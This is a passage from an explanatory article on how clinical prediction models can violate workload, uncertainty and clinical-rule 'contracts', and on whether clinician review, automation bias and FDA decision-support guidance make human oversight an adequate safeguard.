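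For example, in a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 40 have a 25% chance of a long stay, 60 have a 5% chance, and the model predicts these chances correctly. If it raises an alert whenever the chance exceeds 20%, it raises 40 alerts. If staff can respond to only 15, the model breaks its contract even though every probability is right. To fix this, the hospital has to raise the alert threshold, limit alerts to certain patients or employ more staff, rather than improve the predictions.

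In the multi-hospital data, the average error was acceptable, but the models' predicted ranges for length of stay contained the true value far too rarely. Adjusting thresholds or widening the ranges often fixed such violations without making the predictions less accurate. These contracts mostly concern workload and uncertainty rather than clinical rules, such as one about low blood pressure. The same program could check a clinical rule if someone wrote down its trigger and limit.

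### Is a clinician's review enough?

When a model breaks a rule that nobody has coded, the remaining safeguard is usually the clinician who reads its output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review model output.

Clinician oversight is valuable because clinicians know things that the record omits and can spot mistakes that no rule covers. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a specialist in patient safety, judges that clinicians are still better than language models at real-world triage. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that clinician oversight, patient safety and practicality should be central to regulation. Its members include companies that make these products, and those companies benefit if others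 are responsible for catching errors.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object mainly to that shift of responsibility. They describe a specialist who reads a thyroid scan as showing a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's answer may lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it takes time and paperwork, and the specialist may be liable for a late diagnosis if the tool was right. They argue that clinicians who are short of time and attention cannot reliably catch the errors of a system whose reasoning they can't see.

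FDA accepts part of this argument. In its decision support guidance, it warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Time pressure makes this worse, so tools for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption. For exempt tools, FDA says developers may need to test whether clinicians can review the recommendations properly, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

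How well review works also depends on the type of violation. A nurse who sees a blood pressure of 84 next to a non-urgent rating can spot the problem from those two values. A violation of a monotonicity rule cannot be seen in one patient's output, and clinicians who compared prostate cancer models showed no overall preference for the one that obeyed such rules. Review is probably weakest against violations inherited from clinicians' labels. If most nurses would rate a certain kind of patient non-urgent despite low blood pressure, a nurse checking the model's output will usually agree with it.

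An automatic check suits simple threshold rules better than clinician review does, and it leaves clinicians more time for cases that need judgement. Someone who asks a chatbot about an asthma attack at home may also have no clinician to review the answer. Whichever safeguard they use, manufacturers should still measure how many violations get through.
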